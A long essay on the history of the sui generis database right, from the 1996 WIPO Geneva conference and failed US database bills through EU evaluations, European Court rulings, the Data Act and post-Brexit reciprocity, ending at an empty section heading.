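The conference opened on Monday, December 2, and spent its first days on procedure. WIPO's *Summary Minutes, Plenary* (1997) show that the two sponsors of the database treaty, the EU and the United States, opposed each other in the longest argument. The EU wanted to cast the votes of its fifteen member states even when their delegates were out of the room. The United States insisted that they be present, and on Tuesday it won by 40 votes to 27, with eight abstentions. Regional groups then bargained over the conference's officers, and the delegates did not elect a president, Esther Mshai Tolle of Kenya, until Thursday.

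Delegations made their opening statements that same Thursday. Lehman spoke of "meaningful and balanced protection for copyright and neighboring rights" but did not mention databases. (Neighboring rights are those of performers, record producers and broadcasters.) An Irish delegate, speaking for the EU, said it wanted full protection for database producers as well as for authors, performers and record producers. The EU called the proposed treaties "absolutely necessary" and warned that there might not be another chance for many years.

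Few others supported the database draft, even in general terms. Switzerland wanted the conference to keep all three treaties under consideration. Israel favored three separate treaties, and Jordan supported the drafts in principle. Nineteen delegations either opposed a database treaty or asked for more work on it first.

The firmest objections came from Asia. Indonesia saw no need for a new right because the Berne Convention already covered databases. The Philippines agreed, adding that contract law protected the investment and that the new protection could be perpetual. India saw no hope for the treaty and questioned whether investment alone should give rise to intellectual property. Pakistan said it was in no position to negotiate because the committee of experts had done too little work on the subject. South Korea thought the treaty premature and wanted a study of its effect on the free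 flow of information. Singapore asked only for further work.

Kenya reported that African governments had agreed in Casablanca in November that databases needed further discussion. Ghana spoke of "major problems with the substantive provisions". South Africa had consulted interested groups at home and found almost unanimous opposition. Nigeria hoped for a timetable for later talks, while Algeria and Namibia asked for more preparation or study. Morocco, the most sympathetic, expected the treaty to encourage investment but wanted exceptions for teaching and research, freedom for each country to choose its form of protection, and an answer on what would happen to folklore stored in databases. Cameroon also favored a treaty but wanted more thought first.

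The Latin American and Caribbean countries had reached a common position on many points of the other two drafts, but their joint statement did not cover databases. Individually, Chile was interested but wanted more analysis, Jamaica asked WIPO to study the effect on developing countries, and Nicaragua proposed a joint commission of developed and developing countries.

Some countries close to the EU also had doubts. Hungary thought the draft needed more debate at WIPO and wanted to compare a copyright-style right with a rule against unfair competition. Poland asked for further study because the draft differed from the Directive. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, attended as an observer and commented in more detail than most governments. It said that the draft allowed fewer exceptions than authors' rights traditionally had, that renewal could make protection perpetual,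 and that the scientists it worked with were worried.

The plenary held no further public debate on the database treaty. On December 11, nine days before the end, the conference agreed that Liedes should prepare consolidated texts of "the two treaties", leaving out the database treaty. WIPO's *List of Documents* (1996) lists a hundred numbered papers, and only three are about databases alone: Liedes's draft, a proposed recommendation dated December 20 and the recommendation as adopted. Governments filed dozens of amendments to the other two drafts but none to the substance of this one, and nobody tried to settle whether protection should last 15 or 25 years.

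On the evening of December 20 the delegates adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty. They then adopted WIPO's *Recommendation Concerning Databases* (1996), which does not commit any government to a treaty. All three were adopted by consensus. The recommendation acknowledges that producers need protection from unfair copying and that users need appropriate access. It expresses interest in "examining further the possible implications and benefits" of a database right, and it calls for WIPO's governing bodies to meet in the first quarter of 1997 to schedule more preparatory work.

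The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Controversial database copyright treaty rejected* (1997) reported that the delegates had scrapped the treaty, while Schrader wrote that they had postponed it. The recommendation's wording, that a treaty "was not negotiated or adopted", is the most exact description, since the delegates never voted on the draft.

In its closing statement, the EU asked for an early program to complete the work on databases. Thirteen countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, including Hungary and Poland, joined the statement. Lehman praised the conference and again did not mention databases.

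### Lack of time or lack of support

There is good evidence that the conference was short of time. It lost more than three of its fifteen working days to procedure. WIPO's *Summary Minutes, Main Committee II* show that the committee in charge of the administrative and final clauses first met on December 17. In its closing remarks, Japan blamed a tight preparation schedule for the failure to agree on some important issues. This schedule hurt the database draft most. The copyright committee had met seven times since 1991 but had treaty articles on databases to discuss only at its last two sessions.

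But the delegates also chose how to use their time. They dropped databases from the work plan about halfway through the conference, with more than a week left. The EU, which wanted the treaty most, filed several amendments to the other drafts but none to this one. The United States did the same, and its filings included a proposal on film and television performers, another difficult subject that the conference failed to settle. Both would probably have filed amendments to the database draft if they had expected to negotiate it.

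The statements of December 5 show why the database treaty did not come up. At the start of the conference, when there was still time for a debate, nineteen delegations already wanted to postpone the treaty or do without it. The draft would normally have needed a two-thirds majority. On the last evening, 86 delegations voted or abstained on a disputed statement about copyright. The EU and the thirteen countries that joined its closing statement had at most 28 votes, and hardly any government outside Europe had spoken in favor of the treaty. These numbers suggest that an extra week would not have been enough, although silent delegations might have come to support the draft. WIPO later had years to return to the subject and produced no treaty.

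A third explanation is that American opponents, including librarians, stopped the treaty. They could claim some of the credit, since the US government had written half of the draft but said nothing in its favor once the conference began. The minutes do not show whether Washington changed the delegation's instructions or Lehman saw that the votes were missing. But India, Indonesia and South Africa had their own objections, and even a determined American delegation would have had trouble winning them over. The United States had won its argument over chips in trade talks, not at WIPO, and in Geneva in 1996 nobody offered access to markets in exchange for a database law. In his closing speech, Lehman even welcomed the fact that countries had reached agreement without threats of retaliation.

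American opposition also cannot fully explain the database treaty's failure. Many of the same groups had fought the administration's copyright bills, which were also stuck in Congress, yet the conference adopted a copyright treaty. Part of the difference is that delegates could remove what they disliked from the copyright draft and still have a treaty. Singapore, for example, opposed a right to control imports but eventually accepted the text because each country could keep its own rule on imported copies. Countries such as India and Indonesia objected to the central idea of the database draft, a property right based on investment, and removing it would have left no treaty.

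The two adopted treaties also required less of Congress than the database treaty, which would have obliged it to create a kind of property that the United States did not have. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Lehman told *The Washington Post* that nothing in the adopted treaties would automatically change how copyright worked in the United States.

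## 1996 to 2005: Congress declines and the WIPO talks lapse

The Geneva conference left Congress free to decide whether to protect databases, and supporters of the new right kept asking for legislation. Members introduced bills in four of the five Congresses that sat between 1995 and 2004. *Sui Generis Database Legislation* (Trosow, 2005) follows each bill through committee. Trosow, a law professor who opposed a property right in data, presents the opponents' case more fully than the producers'.

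### From H.R. 3531 to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The first bill, H.R. 3531, died in the House Judiciary Committee in 1996, although its sponsor, Carlos Moorhead, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee responsible for intellectual property. The bill defined harm to the owner's market so broadly that colleagues who shared a substantial part of a database instead of buying more licences would have broken the law.

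In the spring of 1997 the Copyright Office held meetings with producers, librarians, scientists and telephone companies. According to Trosow, participants generally agreed that nobody should own individual facts and that competitors should not copy large parts of a database and sell them. They disagreed about whether existing law already prevented such copying and whether a new law should cover people who did not compete with the producer. One of the world's largest database producers opposed legislation, while many scientists who worked for industry favored it.

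Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, introduced H.R. 2652 in October 1997. The bill would have made people liable for extracting a substantial part of a collection of information, or using it in commerce, if this harmed the owner's actual or potential market. The Judiciary Committee called this a "minimalist approach" based on unfair competition law. Critics replied that the bill still covered people who were not competitors. The lawyer Jonathan Band pointed out that its definition of information was so broad that a novel might qualify as a collection of words.

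The House passed the bill on May 19, 1998, by voice vote, so there is no record of how members voted. It used a fast procedure normally reserved for uncontroversial bills, although the bill had drawn opposition from library associations, scientific societies, the telephone companies AT&T and MCI, and Dun & Bradstreet, a large seller of business data. The Senate Judiciary Committee never reported the bill or its Senate companion.

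The bill's supporters then put a revised version into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the House passed on August 4. On the same day Andrew Pincus, the Commerce Department's general counsel, sent the Senate a letter about H.R. 2652. He wrote that the administration still favored protection against commercial misappropriation, but that the bill had no equivalent of fair use and might disrupt research. Less than two years earlier the Patent and Trademark Office, part of the same department, had taken a stricter text to Geneva. In September Senator Joseph Lieberman asked the House and Senate negotiators to remove or amend the database provisions in a bill that was "otherwise excellent", and in October the negotiators removed the provisions.

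Trosow suggests that Congress accepted the rest of the Act less critically because legislators felt obliged to carry out the WIPO Copyright Treaty. No treaty obliged them to protect databases. This fits the history of Lehman's "second bite of the apple," in which copyright proposals that had stalled in Congress passed once they had a treaty behind them, while the database proposal failed without one. A treaty might not have been enough, however, because the Commerce Department objected to the bill's content.

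### Could Congress protect what copyright leaves free?

In *Feist*, the Supreme Court had based the originality requirement on the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their writings for limited times. Coble's bills therefore relied on the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. *Intellectual Property Protection for Noncreative Databases* (Schrader and Jeweler 1999), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the bills as creating a misappropriation right under the commerce power.

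The objection is that Congress cannot use one clause of the Constitution to avoid the limits in another. Otherwise, even if the Constitution leaves facts free for everyone to use, Congress could restrict their use by citing its power over commerce. The closest precedent came from bankruptcy law, which the Constitution requires to be uniform. In *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. Gibbons* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a bankruptcy law written for a single railroad and refused to let Congress avoid the uniformity requirement by relying on the commerce power.

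Supporters could cite trademark law as a precedent for using the commerce power. In 1879 the Supreme Court struck down a federal trademark law because a trademark is neither an invention nor an author's writing, and Congress later protected trademarks under the commerce power. But trademark law mainly prevents sellers from misleading buyers about who made a product, whereas a database right restricts copying, as copyright does.

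Supporters of a database law gained a better precedent in 1999, when a federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling unauthorized recordings of live concerts in *United States v. Moghadam*. The court assumed that the copyright clause did not cover unrecorded performances, and found that the ban was not fundamentally inconsistent with that clause. A database law would have had more trouble passing this test, because *Feist* treats the freedom to copy facts as part of the constitutional design but does not suggest that the public has a right to record concerts.

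In *Feist*, however, the Court quoted a copyright treatise that allowed for protecting the results of research through unfair competition law in some circumstances. A narrow ban on selling a rival's data in competition with the rival therefore had a better chance of surviving a court challenge than a general right over collections. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, argued in dissent that H.R. 2652 created the broader kind of right. Its penalties for unauthorized use and its exceptions for small amounts, scholarship and news made it look to her like copyright under another name.

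In the August letter, Pincus also passed on the Justice Department's "serious constitutional concerns," which were mainly about free speech. Copyright restricts what people may publish, but it leaves them free to use the facts and allows fair use. H.R. 2652 would have restricted publishing collected facts, and it did not clearly allow fair use.

No court ruled on the constitutional question, because no bill became law. Constitutional doubts helped stop H.R. 2652 in the Senate, but they do not fully explain why every bill failed. Opponents of the property approach later wrote a bill that avoided most of these doubts, and it also failed.

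### The argument from Europe

Supporters warned that American producers would lose ground in Europe from January 1998, when the member states had to have the database right in force. According to a Patent and Trademark Office report of July 1998, which Schrader and Jeweler quote, competitors in Europe could copy and resell an American firm's database, and European owners of raw data would prefer to work with a European company because it could guarantee protection for the finished product. H.R. 2652 was close enough to the Directive to satisfy the reciprocity condition, according to the report.

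Europe's reciprocity condition gave American database producers a reason to lobby for a similar right at home, just as the American chip law of 1984 had given foreign chip makers a reason to lobby their own governments. Librarians and scientists had no such reason, since they had nothing to sell in Europe and would have borne the costs of the new right in the United States.

The United States also put pressure on the EU over the reciprocity condition, which the US Trade Representative cited as one reason for placing the EU on its 1998 priority watch list. The list names trading partners whose treatment of American intellectual property the US government finds inadequate. This pressure was weak because a report by the US Patent and Trademark Office concluded that TRIPS probably did not require national treatment for the database right.

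Pamela Samuelson, an early critic of the Directive, thought the danger was exaggerated. She wrote to Congress that American companies could still use copyright, contract and unfair competition law in Europe, and called the idea that European firms were waiting to copy American databases in January 1998 "utterly fantastic". If European courts did allow such copying, she argued, the United States could complain to the World Trade Organization. Her argument about contract was stronger, at least where the copyist was a subscriber, than her argument about a trade complaint, given the Patent and Trademark Office's reading of TRIPS.

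Large firms could also claim the European right through a subsidiary, which Schrader and Jeweler described to Congress as an alternative to legislation. This weakens the European argument as it applies to some of its main backers. Reed Elsevier and the Canadian publisher Thomson paid for the study that producers relied on most, by the economists Edward Sherry and Laura Tyson, a former adviser to President Clinton. Reed Elsevier, an Anglo-Dutch company, could already claim the European right for databases it made in Europe, but it lacked protection in the United States.

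The same was true of Warren Publishing, which had lost the case over its listing of cable television systems. Paul Warren testified in October 1997 that internet users could copy and distribute large collections "with the click of a mouse". An American law would have helped against such copying regardless of what the Europeans did.

### Two committees, two bills

Coble tried again in January 1999 with H.R. 354, which made several concessions. It stated the 15-year limit more clearly, did not protect the data that computers use to route internet traffic, and allowed reasonable individual use for teaching and research. A first offence committed willfully for commercial gain could still bring up to five years in prison, but staff of nonprofit research institutions and libraries were exempt from criminal penalties.

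James Neal, who ran the libraries at Johns Hopkins University, testified for five library associations that the concessions were too small. One exemption covered nonprofit research only if the research did not harm the market for the database. Universities are the only market for many scholarly databases, so almost any free use by a university could count as harm. Neal also objected that the bill did nothing about data with a single source, such as the results of a field experiment. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in May 1999.

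This time the opponents had their own bill, H.R. 1858, which went to the House Commerce Committee. It would have prohibited selling or publicly distributing a duplicate of someone else's database in competition with the original. Only the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced it, so producers could not have sued users or threatened to. Courts could have considered whether a producer was the only source of the information and offered it on reasonable terms. This defence would have had some of the effect of the compulsory licences that the EU's member governments had deleted in 1995.

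Suppose a website combined a substantial part of the tractor company's prices with its own crop forecasts in a planning service for farmers. Under H.R. 354, the website could have been liable if the company was about to launch a similar service. Under H.R. 1858, it would have been safe unless its product was substantially the same database. Producers objected strongly to H.R. 1858 because it gave them no legal recourse against end users.

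The Commerce Committee approved H.R. 1858 in August 1999. Each committee then received the other's bill, and neither bill reached the House floor. The committees' dispute was partly about jurisdiction, since the Judiciary Committee oversees the courts and the Commerce Committee oversees the Federal Trade Commission. Supporters of H.R. 354 tried and failed to attach it to a spending bill.

Business opposition had grown. In February 2000 AOL, Amazon, AT&T, the broker Charles Schwab and the US Chamber of Commerce signed a letter against H.R. 354 alongside the library and education groups. Bloomberg, Reuters and Dun & Bradstreet, which all sold data, also signed. In October Coble complained that opponents had first denied the need for a law and then accepted it "as long as they could get a carve-out for themselves".

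Producers never convinced Congress that they were being harmed. Their strongest evidence was that copying had become much faster. The American Intellectual Property Law Association said that when the Court decided *Feist*, most users would have needed six months of continuous downloading to copy an average database, and that the fastest research connections could now do it in under two minutes. But in 2003 librarians wrote that seven years of debate had produced little evidence of actual harm. Trosow's figures, taken from an industry directory, show that the number of databases worldwide rose from 301 in 1975 to 12,111 in 2001, with 6,889 entries from the United States and 921 from England. The figures don't show how many more databases a new law would have brought, but they made it hard to argue that the American industry was in danger.

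In 2001 the chairmen of the two committees had their staffs host meetings between the two sides, which produced no agreement and no bill. Coble's last attempt, H.R. 3261, followed in October 2003. It would have prohibited making a substantial part of a database available in commerce without permission if the information was still timely and doing so harmed the producer and threatened the incentive to produce such databases. The drafters borrowed much of this from *National Basketball Association v. Motorola*, a 1997 appeals court decision on the copying of fresh news. They left out the decision's requirement that the copier compete directly with the producer, except in a clause on news reporting. The bill set no fixed term of protection.

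The Judiciary subcommittee approved H.R. 3261 by 11 votes to 4, and the full committee approved it by 16 to 7 in January 2004. In March the Energy and Commerce Committee, formerly the Commerce Committee, reported against the bill, although Billy Tauzin, its chairman when Coble introduced the bill, was a cosponsor. The committee offered its own bill, H.R. 3872, which treated the misappropriation of a database as an unfair trade practice under the Federal Trade Commission's authority. The House voted on neither bill before Congress adjourned in December.

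### WIPO loses interest

WIPO's governing bodies met in March 1997, as the Geneva recommendation had asked, and called an information meeting for September 17 to 19. Experts from 93 countries attended, and Jukka Liedes again chaired the meeting. The United States spoke first. It had sponsored a treaty the year before but now wanted a full discussion of basic policy before any attempt at international agreement. This account comes from *WIPO Information Meeting on Database Protection* by ICSU/CODATA, which represented the world's scientific unions. The group was hardly neutral, since one of its three delegates was J. H. Reichman, Samuelson's coauthor.

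South Africa spoke for the African countries and proposed a slower sequence of national discussion and study, regional meetings, another information meeting at WIPO and then, if it still seemed appropriate, a committee of experts. Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore also wanted to settle the policy questions first. The EU and most of the European delegations that spoke disagreed and offered the Directive as a model. The official record, WIPO's *Information Meeting on Intellectual Property in Databases* (1997), confirms that many delegations wanted more time and that several saw no need for a new right, though many of the doubters would not rule out some protection for valuable databases. The meeting asked governments for written information by April 1998 and left any further step to WIPO's governing bodies.

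WIPO's copyright committee discussed databases at eight of its first nine sessions. In June 1999 African governments met in Cotonou, Benin, to discuss databases and broadcasting, and fourteen of them sent a report to the committee. In 2002, at the committee's request, WIPO commissioned six studies of how international protection would affect the economies of developing countries and countries in transition, including one on India and one on China. Many governments had asked for this kind of research in 1997, but the studies brought them no closer to agreement.

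WIPO's *Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2003) records a debate at the June 2003 session over whether to keep database protection on the agenda. Egypt asked whether it should be removed, since the studies had led to no real progress. Senegal agreed and thought that unfair competition law might be a better way to protect investment. Brazil had consulted its private sector and found no interest. India saw no consensus and wanted the subject removed for the time being. The United States, the EU, Russia and Romania wanted to keep it. The EU described its experience as positive, although the European Commission had not yet published its evaluation. The United States said that Congress was working on the issue, but Trosow notes that no database bill was pending at the time.

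Liedes concluded that the committee need not discuss databases at every session, and the committee put the subject on the agenda for June 2004. At that session it postponed the discussion again, to the second half of 2005. WIPO's *Protection of Non-Original Databases* describes these steps as a single decision, made in June 2003, to take up databases in June 2004 and November 2005, and after that only if interested delegations asked. The last discussion of the subject that WIPO lists was at the November 2005 session.

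## 1998 to 2026: What the database right achieved and where it spread

In November 2002 the European Union told WIPO's copyright committee that European markets for CD-ROM and online databases had "grown at enormous rates" since the Directive. Beunen (2007) notes in *Protection for databases* that the EU gave no figures, then or in its later submissions. The European Commission was due to report on the right by the end of 2001, but it did not publish its first evaluation until December 12, 2005, a month after WIPO's committee last took up the subject. The figures in that evaluation did not support the EU's claim.

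### Counting databases

Makers do not have to register the European right, so there is no official list of protected databases. Researchers have relied instead on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue that covers the whole world.

Stephen Maurer, an American lawyer, used it first, in a study for the Canadian government. He followed 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France from 1993 to 2001, and interviewed scholars, officials, lawyers and executives (Onsrud 2001, *Database Protection and Academic Research*). Maurer, Onsrud and the Dutch law professor Bernt Hugenholtz published the main result in *Science* in 2001. When the right took effect in 1998, the number of companies entering the market jumped in Britain, France and Germany but not in the United States. Entry in the three European countries then fell back to its earlier rate.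 Maurer advised Canada to wait for clearer results before copying Europe.

Bitton (2008) points out in *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* that Maurer counted new entrants, not all the firms in business. If the companies that entered in 1998 survived, even a single jump in entry could have left the European industry larger for years.

The Commission's 2005 evaluation tested this indirectly by counting databases. According to *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of copyright research, the number of European databases in the directory rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

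Thirteen years later, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) used the same directory because neither Commission officials nor their contractor could find a better source. In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases published in Europe and 14,604 published in the United States.

| Year | Europe | United States | American databases for each European one |
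|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22% of world total | 69% (North America) | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 34% | 60% (North America) | 1.8 |
| 2004 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 databases | 14,604 databases | 3.1 |

The percentages come from the Commission's 2005 evaluation, as Bitton reports them. The Commission wrote that the ratio had worsened from nearly 1:2 in 1996 to 1:3 in 2004, but the shares it reported give roughly 1:3 in both years. Europe caught up considerably between 1996 and 2001, lost all of that gain by 2004, and was in the same position in 2013 as before the Directive.

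### What the figures can and cannot show

Boyle (2004), in *A natural experiment*, compared the Directive to a prescription drug that a government would withdraw until it had reassessed the effects. On this view, the Directive's effects can be judged by comparing Europe, which adopted the database right, with the United States, which did not. But unlike patients in a randomized drug trial, the two economies were not assigned at random, so the comparison works only if their database industries would have followed parallel trends without the right.

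The number of directory entries is a doubtful measure of how much data was on sale in these years. Producers were moving from CD-ROMs, which the directory could count one by one, to web portals that give access to many databases at once, so the number of entries could fall while the amount of data grew. The directory also counts a national archive of court decisions and a short list of addresses as one entry each. American producers were moving to portals too, so the move does not easily explain why Europe's share fell after 2001, though it could if European producers moved earlier or bundled more of their products.

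The Commission's baseline is also a problem because it treated 1998 as the level before the Directive. Britain, Germany and Sweden had the right in force from January 1 of that year, and Maurer's jump happened then. Italy and the Netherlands followed in 1999, Greece and Portugal in 2000, and Ireland and Luxembourg in 2001. If the right had raised production, the increase should have appeared in each country after its own law, which can't be seen in totals for all of Western Europe. Britain would be a useful comparison because its publishers already had copyright in plain lists and gained the least from the new right. British production still rose between 1996 and 2004, and Britain remained Europe's largest producer.

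The figures therefore cannot rule out a small benefit, or that Europe would have fallen further behind without the right. But a large, lasting benefit seems unlikely, because the gap was as wide after fifteen years of protection as before.

Publishers disputed the counts. In the consultation after the 2005 evaluation, the UK's Newspaper Society and an international federation of reproduction rights organizations objected that the directory data were inconclusive, according to Bitton. The Commission had itself called the figures uncertain. But weak data do not help supporters of the right show that the growth they had promised happened.

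A Commission survey also supported the publishers. It went to 500 producers in Western Europe, and 101 answered. Three quarters of the respondents knew of the right, and 80 percent of these felt protected or well protected by it. Respondents said it gave them legal certainty and made databases easier to market. Their approval is not surprising, since they benefited from the right, and it doesn't measure how many databases they would have made without it.

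The best argument for the database right is that it lets a publisher sue a stranger who copies data from its website, whereas a contract binds only the publisher's customers. Most of the database makers at a workshop held for *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018) called the right effective for this reason, usually in combination with contracts and technical locks.

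However, the right can protect an investment without having caused it. In the survey for the 2018 evaluation, most owners said that the Directive had not influenced their decision to collect data, set up a database or check its contents. In the Commission's separate public consultation, which drew 113 replies, about half the owners said that the right had encouraged investment in data processing or stimulated production. Both samples were small and consisted of volunteers. If an owner would have built the database anyway, the right gives the owner more security and leaves users worse off without increasing the supply of databases.

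The critics' fears also went largely unconfirmed. In 2018 the European Commission found no evidence that the right seriously restricted competition. Users worried more about prices and contract terms than about the Directive. But three quarters of respondents from universities and research thought the Directive failed to balance the interests of makers and users, and only 18 percent of users had relied on the exception for teaching and research.

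Neither evaluation led to repeal. In 2005 the Commission listed four options, from abolishing the whole Directive to leaving it alone, and predicted considerable industry resistance to abolishing the right. In 2018 Fisher and colleagues advised the Commission not to overlook abolition. They also suggested a five-year term that owners could renew without limit if they registered the database and deposited a copy. Davison, in *Database Protection*, considered the Directive a mistake but thought legislators could hardly undo such a right once people held it. In *Please share nicely* (August 2021), van Eechoud still saw no clear evidence that the right was effective.

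### How judges and legislators narrowed the right

The EU took the right away from some kinds of data. The European Court of Justice made the first and largest cut on November 9, 2004, in four cases about sports data.

In the best known of the four cases, the British Horseracing Board, which then governed the sport, spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, owners, jockeys and races. The Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for putting the names of the runners in each day's races on its website. The Directive protects spending on "obtaining" contents, which the Court took to mean finding and collecting materials that already exist. The Board's spending on deciding which horses would run in which race did not count, because it went into creating the data. The other three cases concerned football fixtures, and the Court likewise reasoned that a league needs no particular effort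 to collect a list it has drawn up itself.

SCL's *ECJ Delivers Blow to Database Owners*, a commentary for technology lawyers, summarizes the ruling as denying protection to a database that is a by-product of its maker's main activity if the investment went into that activity. *Abuse of Database Right* (Hugenholtz 2005) lists what national courts had protected before the ruling, including telephone directories, television guides, hit parades and collections of hyperlinks. Telephone companies, broadcasters and sports organizers had used the right to control products that others made from these organizations' data.

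The ruling had some of the effect that compulsory licences would have had if the member governments had not deleted them in 1995. When information has only one source, that source has often created it, as with a timetable, and competitors could now copy such information without a licence under the database right. A weather service's measurements of a storm may also be the only ones in existence, but the service records the storm rather than creating it. Fisher and colleagues still found the status of recorded data unclear in 2018.

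The Court also limited what counts as a substantial part. As Beunen explains, a court must ask how much the maker invested in obtaining, checking or presenting the part that was copied, not how much the part is worth. If someone copies a few recent prices from the tractor company in the earlier examples, those prices are not a substantial part unless they were costly to collect, even if farmers badly want them. The company still has the database right because it gathers prices from auctions that other people run, whereas an auction house that lists the lots in its own sales probably has no such right.

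A database owner without the right can still impose contract terms, and may have more freedom to do so than an owner who has it. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court held that the Directive's ban on contract terms that take away users' rights does not apply to databases that the Directive does not protect. An airline with an unprotected database may therefore use its website's terms to forbid visitors from reusing its flight data, whereas the owner of a protected database must let lawful users take insubstantial parts.

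The second important limit concerned harm to the maker's investment. CV-Online, a Latvian recruitment website, sued Melons, whose search engine indexed job advertisements from several sites and linked to the originals. In June 2021 the Court held that copying and indexing a substantial part of a database in this way is extraction and re-utilization. But the maker can forbid it only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering the investment through the normal operation of the database. The Court told national judges to weigh that risk against the interests of users and of competitors with new products.

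Article 7 of the Directive forbids taking a substantial part of a database whether or not the taking does damage. In *CV-Online*, however, the Court added a test of harm, relying on recital 42, which says that the right covers acts by users that "harm the investment". The decision moved the law some way back toward the 1992 proposal against unfair extraction, and closer to the American bills that required harm to the producer's market. A search engine that sends job seekers to CV-Online's own pages might even help the company recover its costs, while one that showed the complete advertisements and kept the visitors would be in a much weaker legal position.

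Between the two rulings, the EU's 2019 copyright directive created exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. Research organizations may copy protected databases for this purpose, and so may anyone else with lawful access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right.

The Court's distinction was harder to apply to machines that record data. A sensor in a factory robot measures something and sorts the result at the same time, and the European Commission conceded in 2018 that it was becoming difficult to tell whether such devices create or obtain data. Germany's highest civil court had treated motorway traffic data as a protected database in 2010. According to *The Role of EU Trade Secrets Law in the Data Economy*, some scholars wanted compulsory licences for databases with a single source, while others preferred access rights that would override the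 database right.

Legislators chose the second approach in the Data Act, a December 2023 regulation that lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and share it with others. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data that a connected product or related service covered by the Act obtains or generates. The Act has applied since September 12, 2025. If a farmer's tractor records its fuel use and engine faults, the manufacturer cannot use the database right to keep those records from the farmer or an independent mechanic the farmer chooses. The file of auction prices is outside the Act, so the database right still protects it.

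### Where the right spread

Most of the countries that adopted the right did so as part of a larger agreement with the EU. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the single market but not the EU, put the Directive into national law on the same terms as the members. The ten countries that joined in 2004 had to accept EU law as a whole and have their database laws ready by accession, so they passed them between 1999 and 2003. Romania and Bulgaria did the same before joining in 2007, as did Croatia before joining in 2013.

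The Commission used trade and association agreements to spread the right to other countries. In 2005 Hugenholtz counted more than fifty states that had adopted it or were about to, including most of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. That count appears to include the 25 countries then in the EU and the three others in the single market, which leaves a little over twenty elsewhere.

A few countries acted without such an agreement. Mexico's copyright law of 1996 gives non-original databases five years of protection. South Korea added a five-year right for database producers to its copyright law in 2003. *Sharing Research Data and Intellectual Property Law*, a guide for scientists, covers both the Korean and European rights because they can apply to someone who downloads research data in those countries. Andolina notes that Russia adopted a regime for non-original databases after the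 Commission had published its doubts.

A non-EU country could not secure protection in the EU for its database producers just by passing its own law. The Council also had to conclude an agreement under Article 11(3). *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2006), a set of slides from an EU meeting with candidate countries, lists the first such agreement, which took effect on November 1, 2003. Britain signed it on behalf of the Isle of Man, an island in the Irish Sea with about 80,000 people. The slides, which date from more than eight years after the right came into force, mention no other agreement.

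Bitton found that the reciprocity condition did not bring many foreign companies to Europe either, and considers it futile. Some member states had also enforced it loosely. Luxembourg left it out of its law, and Germany did not require a company with a registered office there to have a genuine link to the economy.

Switzerland is surrounded by countries that have a database right, but it had not adopted one when *Taxonomic information exchange and copyright* described the legal position of Plazi, a Swiss organization that publishes scientific descriptions of species. Plazi bases its rules on Swiss law partly because that law has no database right. European protection does not attract an organization that wants others to reuse its data, because such an organization gains nothing from a right to stop them.

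### Britain after 2020

The clearest test of reciprocity began on January 1, 2021, when EU law ceased to apply in Britain. British law had contained the database right since 1998, in nearly the same words as the Directive. Despite this comparable protection, the EU began treating British producers as foreign, and Britain closed its own right to new databases from the EU at the same time.

Suppose a publisher in Leeds compiles a file of tractor prices like those of the Ohio and Paris publishers. If it completed the file in 2019, it can sue a copyist in Lyon until the end of 2034, because Britain and the EU agreed that databases protected before 2021 would stay protected for the rest of their term. If it completed a new file in 2026, it has the right only in Britain. The Lyon firm may copy the prices and sell them to French farmers, but selling them to farmers in Yorkshire would infringe the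 British right. Similarly, the Paris publisher would have no British right in a new file to enforce against a rival in Leeds.

Constant updating once kept such a file protected indefinitely, but it now works against the Leeds publisher. A substantial update counts as a new database, and the publisher has not qualified for EU protection on new databases since 2021. The old prices remain protected in France, but the new ones probably are not. The publisher's remaining options are the ones Americans have had since 1998, such as stricter contracts or a working subsidiary in Dublin.

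According to Bitton, Britain opposed the reciprocity condition during negotiations on the Directive and wanted to give foreigners the right without it. After leaving the EU, however, Britain limited the right in new databases to British nationals, residents and businesses.

Neither the EU nor the UK has restored the other's access to its database right. Their December 2020 trade agreement did not do so, and the plans for closer relations announced at their May 2025 London summit did not mention databases. Nothing in the Directive prevents an agreement. The Council made one for the Isle of Man, and British law looks at least as comparable to EU law as the island's. A plausible reason there is none is that few companies have asked. In 2018 the European Commission was already describing the right as low-profile and of limited interest to stakeholders, and large publishers can use subsidiaries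 on both sides of the Channel to get protection.

British and EU law may also diverge. British courts do not have to follow *CV-Online*, which the European Court decided five months after the split, and Article 43 of the Data Act does not apply in Britain. If a British court decided that a British manufacturer's machines obtained sensor data rather than created it, the manufacturer might therefore still claim the database right in that data, which its competitors in the EU can no longer do.

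## Why the database right stayed regional

Outside the European Union and Britain, the database right spread mainly to countries that accepted it as part of a larger agreement with the EU. There are five common explanations for why it went no further: American law and politics blocked it, the reciprocity condition was too weak, nobody could show that the right worked, poorer countries saw only costs, and the agenda of the 1996 Geneva conference was too full. All five may be partly true, so it helps to ask which would have stopped the right by itself, and whether the same obstacles stopped other agreements.

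### How far each explanation goes

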